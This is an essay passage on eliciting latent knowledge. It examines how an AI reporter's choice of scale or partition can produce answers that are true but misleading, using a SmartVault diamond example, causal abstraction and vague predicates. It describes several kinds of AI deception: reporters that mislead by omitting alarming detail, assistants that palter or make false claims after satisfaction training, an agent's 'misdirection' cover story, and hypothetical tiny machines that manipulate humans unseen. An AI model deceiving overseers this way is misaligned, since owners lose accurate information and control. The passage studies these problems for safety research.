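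Averages also agree across scales, as long as each coarse cell keeps the average for everything inside it. Suppose the pedestal is 0 miles from the vault, the van 4, the warehouse 10 and the place abroad 500. The diamond's expected distance from the vault is 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.20 × 500 = 103 miles. The cell "outside the vault" has a probability of 0.65 and an average distance of about 158 miles, which also gives about 103. This average doesn't help much in finding the diamond, since none of the four places is close to 103 miles from the vault.

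Friedl and colleagues list several readings of a question about an uncertain variable, including as a request for its expected value, for the system's probability for each value, for whether the system believes any value to be the right one, or for the system's best guess. They adopt the best-guess reading and note that each of the others would need its own definition of honesty. They also cite Heinrich's theorem that no scoring rule rewards reporting the most probable value in the way that proper scoring rules reward reporting one's probabilities. A short list of possible answers avoids this problem, because a reporter that earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one does best by naming the most probable entry. For a continuous quantity, designers would have to make a list before using this reward, and their choice of list could change the best guess.

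### Assertions and the lottery paradox

Suppose a cautious designer has the reporter assert every statement with a probability above 0.6, and no others. It would assert that the diamond is not on the pedestal (0.65), not in the van (0.75), not in the warehouse (0.80) and not abroad (0.80). These statements cannot all be true, because the diamond is in one of the four places.

Taken separately, the assertions do not depend on scale. The reporter asserts "It is outside the vault" at every acceptable level because its probability is always 0.65. The conflict comes from combining assertions, since the first two denials have only a 0.40 probability of both being true.

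Philosophers know this problem as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who believes every claim that is at least that probable will believe that each individual ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win.

Raising the threshold helps only for a particular list of possibilities. At 0.7, the reporter stops denying that the diamond is on the pedestal but still denies the other three places. A listener will conclude that the diamond is on the pedestal, which the reporter would not assert because its probability is 0.35. At 0.8, the reporter makes none of the four denials. But if a finer list has no cell with a probability above 0.01, the reporter can deny every cell even at a threshold of 0.98. For any threshold below 1, the paradox returns if the list divides the possibilities finely enough.

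*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb, 2014) avoids the paradox by requiring more than a high probability. All of a person's beliefs must follow from one strongest belief, and that belief must be stable, meaning that its probability would stay above some threshold, which can be one-half, whatever the person learned that was compatible with it. The person's beliefs therefore can't contradict each other, but what the person can rationally believe depends on the partition.

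In the diamond example, the question "Is it still in the vault?" has only two cells, and "outside the vault" is stable. Its probability is 0.65, and any information the two cells can express would either rule it out or leave its probability at least that high. On the four-location partition, "outside the vault" is no longer stable. Given that the diamond is either on the pedestal or in the warehouse, its probability drops to 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. "In the country" also fails, though narrowly. Given that the diamond is either in the warehouse or abroad, the probability that it is in the country is exactly one-half, which is not above the threshold. The only stable proposition on this partition is that the diamond is in one of the four places.

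| Partition | Strongest stable belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vault / outside the vault | Outside the vault | 0.65 |
| In the country / abroad | In the country | 0.80 |
| Vault / elsewhere in the country / abroad | In the country | 0.80 |
| Four locations | One of the four | 1 |

A reporter that followed this rule would never contradict itself within one partition, but its answers from different partitions could mislead when combined. If the owner asked the vault question and then the country question, the reporter would answer "outside the vault" and "in the country". Together these imply that the diamond is in the van or the warehouse, which has a probability of 0.45, so it is more likely false than true. On the three-cell partition, which covers both questions, the reporter would not say that the diamond had left the vault.

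Kelly and Lin (2012), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, give reasons to doubt that any useful rule gives consistent beliefs without depending on the partition. They defend a family of rules for accepting uncertain propositions. Under these rules, whatever follows logically from accepted propositions is also accepted, and the lottery paradox doesn't arise. But they prove a series of what they call trivialization theorems against requiring such rules to be invariant across questions. Dependence on the question therefore extends beyond Leitgeb's theory.

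The tension appears under a simple rule that discards any cell less than 0.6 times as probable as the most probable one. Among the four locations, the rule discards the warehouse and abroad (each 0.20, below 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21) and leaves "on the pedestal or in the van". For the vault question, it discards the vault (0.35, below 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39) and leaves "outside the vault". Each answer is consistent within its own question, but an owner who heard both would conclude that the diamond was in the van, which has a probability of only 0.25.

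### What happens if someone changes it?

The owner may also want to know what would happen if someone took a particular action. Friedl and colleagues restrict their account of honesty to questions about the values of variables, and mention causal structure as a possible extension. Causal questions raise a difficulty that probabilities alone don't resolve.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain it using a simplified medical example with invented numbers. Total cholesterol has two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Each component is either low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are high. The probability of heart disease depends on the components as follows:

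| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor plans to set a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The probability of heart disease will be 0.1 if the treatment does this with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 if it does so with low HDL and high LDL. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same instruction could protect or harm the patient. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation like this ambiguous, because setting the defined variable (total cholesterol) doesn't determine the variables that define it (HDL and LDL).

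The probability of heart disease among people in this population with medium total cholesterol has a definite value. Of the whole population, 32% have low HDL and high LDL, and 12% have the reverse, so the probability is (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1)/0.44, or about 0.61. This calculation weights the two combinations by how common they are in the population. A treatment can produce them in different proportions, so the coarse variable, total cholesterol, isn't enough to predict the treatment's result.

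A randomised trial would not necessarily reveal the problem. If every patient took the same drug, the trial would produce a single figure, which would not show that another drug that changed total cholesterol by the same amount might have the opposite effect. Methods that infer causes from data can also go wrong if they assume that manipulations are unambiguous. In the example, HDL causes another condition, Disease 1. Given data on total cholesterol and the diseases, such a method would return the result that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1, even though raising HDL increases the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. A method that allows for ambiguity has to return "can't tell" for this question.

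A coarse variable can still support a causal answer about one outcome even when it can't for another. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that heart disease has a probability of 0.1 at low total cholesterol, 0.3 at medium and 0.8 at high, whichever component is raised. Total cholesterol then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on Disease 1 still depends on which component is raised.

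Here is a stylised version for the vault, again with invented numbers. The last column gives the probability that the owner will have the diamond by morning if it is in each place tonight:

| Place | Predictor's probability | Owner has it by morning |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Warehouse | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Abroad | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If the owner asks, "Supposing it has left the vault, will I have it by morning?", the reporter can answer 0.24/0.65, or about 37%, at any acceptable scale. But if the owner asks, "Would I have it by morning if we took it out of the vault?", the answer is 20%, 90% or 5%, depending on where they take it. An owner who mistook the 37% for an answer to the second question might decide against moving the diamond to the warehouse, where it would be fairly safe.

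### When a coarse causal model is good enough

Research on causal abstraction asks when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a fine one. A typical requirement is interventional consistency, which *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) credits to Rischel. Write do(x) for an intervention that sets some fine variables to the values x, and let α be the map from fine values to coarse ones. In simplified notation, the requirement is that

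α(P(Y | do(x))) = P(Y′ | do(α(x)))

for every intervention in a chosen set, where Y stands for any outcomes in the fine model and Y′ for the corresponding coarse outcomes. On the left, somebody intervenes in the fine model and then describes the result coarsely. On the right, they describe the intervention coarsely and then carry it out in the coarse model. The two routes must lead to the same distribution. This resembles the condition for probabilities to agree, but with interventions added, and it is much harder to meet.

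The vault table fails this test. The coarse description treats moving the diamond to the van and moving it to the warehouse as "outside the vault", so the right-hand side is the same for both, but the left-hand side is 0.20 for the van and 0.90 for the warehouse. If the only permitted intervention is to move the diamond to the warehouse, the coarse model can pass by giving "outside the vault" a value of 0.90. Spirtes and Scheines's second example passes if heart disease is the only outcome and fails if Disease 1 is also an outcome. A reporter therefore can't call a coarse causal model faithful without specifying which interventions and outcomes it covers.

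One response to failure is to choose a meaning for the ambiguous intervention. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) considers what it would mean to set a coarse value that two fine values share. It rejects some natural definitions as arbitrary and extreme, since a practitioner would be unlikely to have them in mind. It instead defines setting the coarse value as a particular soft intervention, which uses a probability distribution over the fine interventions in place of a single fixed value. The proposal resembles earlier work by Judea Pearl on interventions of the form "set X to x₁ or x₂".

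This makes the question answerable, but the answer depends on the distribution. If a reporter reused the predictor's weights for the three places outside the vault, its answer about moving the diamond would be 37%, because those weights reflect where a thief might take it. If it used weights for where the owner's guards would take the diamond, its answer might be close to 90%. The owner can't assess either answer without knowing which weights the reporter used.

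Passing a formal test may not be enough either. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that existing definitions of abstraction do not always preserve interventional validity, which roughly means that a model's predictions about interventions hold for the real actions those interventions represent. In one example, an abstraction turns a valid model into an invalid one, even under the strictest definition of a widely studied type. The paper also shows that existing definitions can forbid abstracting an invalid detailed model into a valid coarse one, so a finer model is not automatically a safer basis for causal answers. It argues that somebody has to specify which real actions count as which interventions, because adding another model to interpret the first would raise the same question again.

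In the SmartVault, the candidate plan can remove some of this ambiguity. The predictor takes a specific sequence of actions as its input, so a question about that plan specifies what the actuators will do. A general question from the owner, such as "Would it be safer outside the vault?", is still ambiguous because it covers many plans at once.

### How many objects are in the bag?

In Christiano's example, the question "How many objects are in the bag?" makes sense in the human's model, but the AI's model has only parts that join and separate, so it doesn't contain a number to report.

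Suppose that the bag contains six lumps of clay in a row, and that the AI represents how firmly each lump sticks to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. The five joints have strengths of 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.95. A reporter could count two neighbouring lumps as one object if the joint between them is at least as strong as some threshold. The count is then one plus the number of weaker joints:

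| Threshold | Joints weaker than the threshold | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |

The AI represents the strength of every joint exactly, so it has no uncertainty here. A reporter that gave probabilities would output "two, with probability 1" at one threshold and "three, with probability 1" at another. Probabilities resolved the conflict between best guesses because all the levels divided up the same possibilities for the same question. Here, changing the threshold changes which of the AI's histories count as "two objects". The proof above doesn't apply, because it requires every level to assign the same fine states to each answer.

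This also differs from a case in which the AI is too coarse to give a count, because more detail about the clay wouldn't help unless it showed something about the joints that settled what a person would call an object. Some facts about the bag are the same at every threshold. For example, the objects' weights add up to the same total however the reporter divides the clay. "There is more than one object" is true at every threshold above 0.2, so an owner who only needs to know that doesn't have to choose an exact threshold. Whether there is a right answer about the exact number depends on whether anything about human usage selects a threshold.

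### What the reporter could output instead

For the location questions, the reporter could give probabilities that all come from one distribution. Designers would then need to replace Friedl and colleagues' best-guess definition of honesty. A natural replacement would require each stated probability to equal the system's own. Friedl and colleagues chose assertions partly because they are conceptually simpler and partly because current language models make ordinary statements of fact in conversation. A reporter could still explain the reversal in ordinary sentences: "There is a 65% chance that it has left the vault, although no single place outside is as likely as the pedestal."

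If the owner wants only plain assertions, the reporter could choose a partition fine enough to answer every question the owner is likely to ask, guess one cell, and derive every answer from that guess. On the three-cell partition, the best guess is "elsewhere in the country" (0.45), which gives "no" to the vault question and "yes" to "Is it in the country?" The answers can't conflict, but they depend on the partition, because on the four-location table the best guess would be the pedestal.

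The reporter could also keep track of its assertions and add a new one only if the probability that all of them are true stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it could answer "outside the vault" to the first question but could not then add "in the country", because the probability that both are true is only 0.45. If the country question came first, it could answer "in the country" (0.80) but would have to withhold "outside the vault". This removes the lottery paradox, but it makes the answers depend on the order of the questions. An owner who asked about the country first might not hear that the diamond had probably left the vault. The reporter could avoid that by giving the probability whenever it withholds an assertion.

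Causal answers need a description of the action. For the cholesterol question, Spirtes and Scheines consider listing every possible effect, putting prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or answering "can't tell". They think the full list is the most informative answer when nothing more is known, and that a single figure is misleading if it gives no sign that others are possible. The reporter could likewise answer, "90% if you take it to the warehouse, 20% if it goes in the van and 5% if it goes abroad." If the owner has already chosen a plan, the reporter needs to give only the figure for that plan.

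For the bag, the reporter should state what it counts as one object, for example "three objects, if lumps that come apart with a light pull count as separate". It could also give the count at another threshold if the difference might matter to the owner. Someone deciding how much clay to order can use the weight instead.

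## Can an answer be true at its own scale and still mislead?

Suppose the diamond is in a robber's bag in the lobby. The owner asks, "Is the diamond in the building?" and the reporter answers "yes". The answer is true, it agrees with the predictor's model, and it is exactly as detailed as the question. Under Friedl and colleagues' definitions, it would be both truthful and honest. But the owner will probably conclude that nothing is wrong and leave the doors unlocked.

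### Lying, misleading and choosing a scale

In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul separates what a speaker says from what a listener infers. On her definition, roughly, people lie if they say something they believe to be false while vouching for its truth. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives her example of President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If the relationship was already over, the present-tense statement was true, but it suggested that there had never been one. The reporter's "yes" is true and misleading in the same way, except that it relies on a broad place, while Clinton's statement relied on a narrow time.

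Vague wording makes it even easier to mislead without lying. In another of Saul's cases, a nurse who wants a patient to die tells a colleague holding a bottle of heart medicine that the patient has "had enough". This could mean enough heart medicine or enough of what is in that bottle. Saul counts such a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes that every acceptable reading of it is false. If the SmartVault's owner asks "Is everything secure?" during the robbery, a reporter could say "yes" without lying as long as the locks are working, because the answer is true on one reading.

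Saul argues that misleading someone is not in general morally better than lying to them, though many people think it is. One defence of the common view is that a misled listener is partly responsible for drawing the false conclusion. Saul replies that a mugger is no less to blame when the victim has carelessly walked through a dangerous area. Her reviewer finds the comparison unsettling, because the listener has to form the false belief, whereas the victim of a mugging doesn't have to do anything. For the SmartVault, this dispute over blame matters little, because the owner loses the diamond either way.

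Keeping quiet is harder to classify. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, agrees that lying is no worse than deceiving by implication, but he thinks there is a principled break further along the spectrum from lying to mere lack of openness. Definitions of half-truth usually make intention the dividing line. *Beware of deception* (2023), a paper on detecting half-truths automatically, defines one as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reports a similar condition for withholding information: the speaker believes something is false, doesn't tell the listener so, and intends the listener to believe it.

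It is unclear whether a reporter has intentions, but its designers can check how its level of detail varies. If it answers every yes/no question with a bare "yes" or "no", whatever has happened, its answer about the building isn't dishonest. The answer is unhelpful unless the owner only needed it for an inventory, but an owner who knows the rule can ask a narrower question. Now suppose the reporter answers "yes, on its pedestal" on ordinary days and "yes" on the day of the robbery. Both answers are true, but the reporter leaves out the diamond's exact location when that detail would alarm the owner. It is reasonable to call that dishonest, even if nobody can identify an intention behind it. An owner who knew about the pattern could infer from the bare "yes" that the diamond had left its pedestal, so the pattern deceives only people who don't know about it.

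Friedl and colleagues' definition doesn't detect this kind of dishonesty because it assesses each answer separately. In *Deception through Half-Truths*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2019) modelled an attacker who hides some facts from an unsuspecting decision-maker, and proved that the resulting decisions can be arbitrarily bad. They also proved that finding the best facts to hide is computationally hard in general, even approximately, although it is easier in some special cases. This is only mildly reassuring, since a reporter could do plenty of harm by hiding other facts.

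### Do language models do this?

Language models can produce true but misleading statements, and training can make them do it more. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that had product information customers couldn't see. One behaviour they measured was paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training aimed at satisfying users, the assistants paltered much more often, and the estimated harm that paltering did to users' decisions nearly doubled. The assistants' internal estimates of the truth hadn't worsened as much, so the problem was mostly in what they reported.

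However, the assistants did not remain literally truthful after training. When its information showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, one model claimed the product had it 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8% before training. The figures for paltering are less certain than those for false claims, because another language model assigned the labels, and people who applied the same labels agreed with one another only slightly.

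*Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that must balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done. In their written reasoning, some of the models explicitly distinguish lying from misdirection. One model wanted to take over a task without revealing that a colleague was underprepared for it, and its reasoning describes a proposed cover story as "a slight misdirection but not a lie about anything sensitive".

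There is less evidence that models mislead by choosing a coarser scale. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision, then asked for a neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome. Across 160 scenarios, the models included nearly all the facts in both summaries. The institutional goal raised the share of the original numbers they dropped by less than 4 percentage points for every model. The presentation changed more. Favourable facts tended to move ahead of adverse ones, and all 12 models described the facts in more favourable terms, for instance by calling a maximum cost "just" $8,900.

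But *JANUS* measures specificity by counting only numbers, so it would miss a change from "in a robber's bag" to "in the building". It also gave the models a short list of facts already written in human terms, whereas a reporter has to select from everything the predictor represents and so has far more opportunity to leave things out.

### Tiny machines

In the lobby example, the missing detail is easy to express, and the owner would understand it at once. The missing detail is harder to convey in Christiano's example, where an AI's plan involves building tiny machines of a kind people have no concept of. The machines could easily overpower humanity, and computers made from them are steering the future. The translation map c drops the machines because nothing in the human's model corresponds to them, so the translated world looks like one in which humans are in charge.

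The reporter may therefore answer "yes" when people ask whether they are in control, safe, and free to think things through, even though the machines are manipulating their thinking.

This "yes" is worse than the one about the building because it is probably false. Control is a human concept, and people who don't steer the future don't have it. The map merges histories in which humans are in control with histories in which they aren't, so its scale is not acceptable for this question, although it might be acceptable for asking whether a cat is in the room.

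Christiano originally expected this to be a severe problem but came to think, tentatively, that it is survivable. People don't need to understand everything now, because if they stay safe, can deliberate well, and have an AI that keeps their options open, they will eventually learn about the machines and can decide then what to do. The machines can prevent this only by interfering with people's safety or deliberation, and people can describe both in their own terms. He therefore thinks that only the consequences people can understand matter.

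His example is a set of machines that slightly alter seemingly random events in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. Paperclips stand in for any goal that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Even without knowing how the machines work, people can see that these events all push in one direction.

Christiano also considers two reasons the AI might be unable to report the consequences. First, it might know about the machines but look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades. He replies that an AI that is causing such harm, or could prevent it, must be reasoning about the long term in some way, and people could ask about that reasoning. Second, the computers made of tiny machines might do the reasoning themselves. But then the AI must either understand in general terms why those computers will act as they do or be simulating them, and in both cases there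 is something to translate.

### Consequences that are slow, spread out or only statistical

Christiano's argument requires someone to look for the consequences at a scale where they are visible. Suppose that each day the machines have a 0.1% chance of permanently changing a person's mind about something important. If the person asks each morning whether they will get through the day with their judgement intact, the reporter can accurately answer "almost certainly" every time. But over ten years, the probability that their judgement has changed is 1 − 0.999^3,650, or about 97%. To learn this from the reporter, the person would need to ask about the whole decade.

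Statistical effects are harder to notice. Suppose people would choose a pro-paperclip option half the time without the machines and 51% of the time with them. That adds an average of one pro-paperclip choice in every 100, and chance alone often produces a difference of five. It takes about 22,500 choices for the expected bias to reach three standard deviations, a common informal standard for ruling out chance. If 22,500 people make one choice each, no individual's history contains anything unusual.

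More detail about any one choice wouldn't reveal the bias, which is visible only in a coarser description that combines many choices. A predictor that represents the 51% directly could report it without waiting for the data. But if the reporter translates the cause of each choice as "chance", because that is the nearest human concept, the report will leave out the bias.

Christiano and colleagues accept losses of this kind in narrow elicitation. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he picks 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. The researchers would accept "randomness" as the explanation. They also say that narrow elicitation doesn't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Nor is it meant to reveal machines that could influence someone's brain but are currently doing very little.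 Such machines have no consequences yet, so questions about consequences would reveal them only if someone asked what would happen in a conflict.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests handling subtle manipulation by comparing possible futures. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to paperclips. The viewer may see nothing wrong with how they reached that decision. But beforehand, they didn't much care which advertisement they saw, and in almost all the futures where they see a different one, they think the paperclip plan is bad. That is a reason to distrust the one future where they approve of it, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

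This comparison would also go wrong if most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, because the future in which people breathe ordinary air and stay sane would then be the unusual one. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by favouring conditions like the ones humans are adapted to. They think this approach is plausible but needs much more work, partly because an AI might not be able to answer the questions the approach requires about what could have happened.

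Christiano's reply is therefore stronger for planned harm than for unintended harm, because planning involves predictions that a reporter could translate. If the AI doesn't predict an unintended harm, it has no latent knowledge of that harm to report, and the problem is outside ELK.

### Asking why it looks the same

The 2021 report's other approach is to ask about causes. The owner asks why the object on camera looks the same as it did yesterday. The expected explanation is that the same object is still there, nothing has happened to it, and the camera is working. The picture could also have other causes. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a screen. If the camera shows people, they might be automata, actors, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

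All these alternatives look normal only because someone deliberately made them look that way. A screen could show anything, so if it shows a diamond on a pedestal, somebody chose that picture. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish the expected story from these alternatives, but they don't require it to describe what happened instead. They would even accept "it just happened by chance", or a statement that something the reporter can't explain caused the result.

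The method works well in the lobby. If the owner asks, "Why is the diamond still in the building?", the expected answer is that nobody has moved it, but the true answer is that the robber hasn't reached the door yet. The method also catches some tiny machines. If Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and a machine that has replaced part of his brain makes him say "Paris", it would be wrong to say he gave that answer because he learned it in school. This case differs from the random number because people have a definite story about how Bob knows the capital, and that story is false.

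The question divides histories by why something happened instead of by what is there. It needs only two cells, one for the expected story and one for everything else, so the reporter doesn't have to find a human description of the machines. This is an advantage over asking for more detail about objects.

It doesn't remove the choice of scale, though, because explanations can also be coarse or fine. "Nothing that has happened so far has taken it out of the building" is true of a diamond on its pedestal and of one in a robber's bag. "Nobody has touched it" becomes false as soon as a cleaner dusts the diamond. The owner probably means something in between, such as "it is where the staff intend it to be", and somebody has to specify that. The owner also has to decide how far back the explanation should go, because the staff might have moved the diamond to the lobby themselves after receiving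 a forged instruction. The reporter still needs a level of detail for the expected explanation, but choosing one is often easier than choosing how to describe the whole world.

### Four rules for how much to disclose

A designer could adopt any of four rules for the reporter's answers. The table shows what each rule might produce in the two cases, assuming the reporter follows it in good faith.

| Rule | Diamond in the lobby | Tiny machines |
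|---|---|---|
| Answer exactly as asked | "Yes." | "Yes", if the map drops the machines |
| Add detail that would change the decision | "Yes, but a robber has it in a bag in the lobby." | "Not for long: this plan lets something else override your decisions." |
| Report at two scales | "In the building; in the lobby." | "Yes" at both scales, unless one of them covers causes |
| Let the asker keep asking | "Yes", then more if the owner asks | "Yes", then more if someone asks about causes or a conflict |

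**Answering exactly as asked** is predictable because the reporter has little freedom to vary its level of detail, so it can't easily become vague only when the news is bad. The drawback is that the owner has to think of every question that matters. A badly trained reporter could also exploit loose wording, as in the question about whether everything is secure, by choosing whichever reading makes the reassuring answer true.

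**Adding detail that would change the decision** is closer to what people do. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, found that people answering yes/no questions often add information relevant to the asker's goals, whereas most of the language models they tested tended to add irrelevant information. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) describes a formal model of this by Hawkins and colleagues. In it, the answerer infers what the asker is probably trying to decide from the question they chose to ask, then scores each possible answer on a combination of how informative it is and how much it helps with that decision.

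Suppose the reporter can't tell whether the owner is checking security or filling in an inventory. Mentioning the robber takes 1 unit of the owner's attention, and saves 100 units if the question was about security. The reporter should then mention the robber whenever the probability of a security check is above 1%, so it doesn't need to be good at guessing the owner's purpose.

The rule does require the reporter to predict well what the owner will conclude and do. Christiano and colleagues similarly propose checking training labels by training an AI critic to point out ways a human judgement could be wrong. They expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and the human's judgement. But a reporter that can identify the fact that would change the owner's mind could also use that ability to leave the fact out. A badly trained reporter could add only the details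 that favour one decision, or treat a security check as an inventory. It could also add so many caveats that the owner stops trusting any answer, and Christiano and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make people uncertain about anything.

**Reporting at two scales** doesn't require the reporter to guess the owner's purpose, but it makes every answer longer, and somebody has to choose the second scale. If the second scale is the room, the owner learns that the diamond is in the lobby. If it is the floor, and the vault and lobby are both on the ground floor, the owner learns nothing useful. For the machines, two scales of human objects are no better than one, so the second part of the answer should cover causes. A reporter free to choose the second scale each time could always pick an uninformative one, so designers would need to fix it in advance. Even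 then, the wording could mislead. The models that Giannouris and colleagues tested kept almost all the facts but still changed the impression they gave. A reporter could do the same by answering "Safely inside the building, in the lobby", which gives the right location but suggests that the diamond is secure.

**Letting the asker keep asking** gives the owner the most control and keeps the first answer short, but it takes time. It also relies on the owner being suspicious, and a reassuring "yes" gives them no reason to be. A badly trained reporter could make its first answer just satisfying enough to end the conversation. Or it could answer each follow-up with more detail of the wrong kind, giving the floor, the room and the exact coordinates without ever mentioning the bag. Designers could rely less on the owner's suspicion by having the system automatically ask one follow-up after every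 answer, such as "Is this true for the reason the owner would expect?" In the lobby example, the reporter would then have to answer "no" or say something false.

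## If no scale is the right one, is honest translation ill-defined or only underspecified?

Every answer about the lobby depends on a translation map, and since researchers have found no scale that is clearly the network's own, a designer may have many maps to choose from. If the maps gave different answers and nothing made one of them right, there would be no honest answer, however well the reporter was trained. The problem would be much smaller if the owner could settle which map was right by explaining what they meant.

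### Four cases

A translation map is admissible if neither the predictor's internals nor human usage rules it out. Usage rules out a map that counts a robber's van as part of the vault. The internals rule out a map that reads the diamond's location from something that varies only with the weather. For a particular question in a particular situation, there are four possibilities:

| Admissible maps | Example | Status of the question |
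|---|---|---|
| All give the same answer | The diamond is in a van ten miles away. Is it in the vault? | Determinate |
| They disagree, but what the owner meant selects one | The van is in the loading bay. Is the diamond in the warehouse? | Underspecified |
| They disagree, and nothing selects one | How many objects are in a bag of half-joined clay lumps, if the owner has no view on what counts as one? | Ill-defined |
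| There are none | What does a certain voter believe, according to a model that represents only whole populations? | Ill-defined |

Maps that differ only in scale can't contradict each other. If one map sends a history to "on the pedestal" and another sends it to "in the vault", both descriptions are true. Two maps disagree only if they put the same history on opposite sides of a line that the question draws, as when one counts the loading bay as part of the warehouse and the other doesn't. The lack of a privileged scale therefore makes honest translation underspecified, but not by itself ill-defined. The reporter has several true answers, and the question, the owner's decision or a chosen weight on detail can select one. Deciding where to put the boundaries is harder, and a finer description has more of them.

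Christiano and colleagues write out the map as a program in one example, which uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects. For one kind of object, which has five cells and moves diagonally, the translator looks for the matching pattern of cells and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. It is hard to think of a sensible alternative to this map. But the humans also have a catch-all category, "Active", for things that grow and shrink randomly. Suppose a pattern grows and shrinks in a cycle too long for them to notice. One map could count it as Active because it looks random to them, and another could exclude it because it isn't random. The predictor already has complete information about the cells, so more information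 about them would not settle which map to use.

### Reporting what every map supports

Vague words raise a similar problem. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but a man with no hair is clearly bald. In "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975), Kit Fine developed a theory, known as supervaluation, in which a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If we replace these ways of making words precise with admissible maps, the reporter asserts what holds on every map, denies what holds on none, and otherwise answers that the matter is indeterminate.

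When the predictor is uncertain, each map gives a probability instead of a yes or no. In the running example, the probability that the diamond is in the warehouse is 0.20 if the loading bay doesn't count and 0.25 if it does. The reporter can assert that the diamond is probably not in the warehouse, because that holds on both maps, but each figure holds on only one.

Now suppose the predictor becomes certain that the van is in the loading bay with the diamond inside. One map gives "in the warehouse" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. Averaging them and answering "50%" would mislead the owner about what to do next. The owner might send a guard to look, but the guard would find the van exactly where the predictor has it and still not know whether the diamond was in the warehouse. The owner needs a definition of "in the warehouse", which might be in the insurance policy. Averaging also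 gives the two maps equal weight, and nothing in the predictor supports that.

Averages also go wrong when the owner combines them. Suppose a second diamond is in another van in the same bay. If the reporter gave 50% for each diamond and the owner treated these as independent probabilities, the owner would conclude that there was a 50% chance that exactly one diamond was in the warehouse. The right figure is 0, because both diamonds are in the warehouse if the bay counts as part of it, and neither is if it doesn't. Fine's theory handles such combinations well. In his example of a blob on the border between pink and red, "The blob is pink and red" is false wherever we draw the line, even though "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are each indeterminate.

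The theory also has an odd consequence. Suppose a chair has 100 parts and somebody replaces them one at a time. On each admissible map, the result is the same chair if at least k original parts remain, where k is between 30 and 70 depending on the map. With 80 original parts left, it is the same chair on every map, and with 10 left, it is a different chair on every map. With 50 left, it is indeterminate whether it is the same chair. Yet on every map there is one replacement that turned the old chair into a new one, so under the rule the reporter must assert that there was such a replacement. If the owner asked which one it was, the reporter could not say, because it differs from map to map. The reporter would do better to give the range over which the maps differ.

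It is also unclear why the range should run from 30 to 70. Nothing in the way people use the word "chair" makes a threshold of 70 admissible and one of 71 inadmissible, so the boundary between "the same chair" and "indeterminate" is itself vague. A designer could add another answer for cases where it is unclear whether "indeterminate" applies, but the limits of that answer would be vague too. The clear cases are unaffected, since a chair with 10 original parts is a different chair whether the lower limit is 25 or 35. But the designers have to decide where "indeterminate" begins, and they could decide badly. A reporter with a very broad set of admissible maps could call almost any theft indeterminate, while a reporter with only one map would never call a case borderline.

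### Chairs, diamonds, strawberries and miasma

Christiano and colleagues think that research on ELK should mostly ignore border cases, but they discuss several to explain what they want from a reporter. In one, a person asks whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI may describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. It should still answer "yes", because the human thinks the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair. If somebody replaced the whole chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, it is less clear whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The reporter can deny that nothing happened on every admissible map, even if the maps disagree about whether it is the same chair.

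The diamond example has a slower version of the same problem. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake with one who replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. They regard only the quick swap as a central example of an undetectable robbery. Halfway through the slow one, admissible maps may give different answers about whether the owner's diamond is still in the vault, even if the predictor has exact information about every atom. The owner's reasons for wanting the diamond can help, since an owner who wants a stone to sell has lost nothing, while one who wants the stone their grandmother wore has lost half of it. An owner with no view can still ask whether somebody has been taking atoms out of the diamond, and every admissible map gives the answer "yes".

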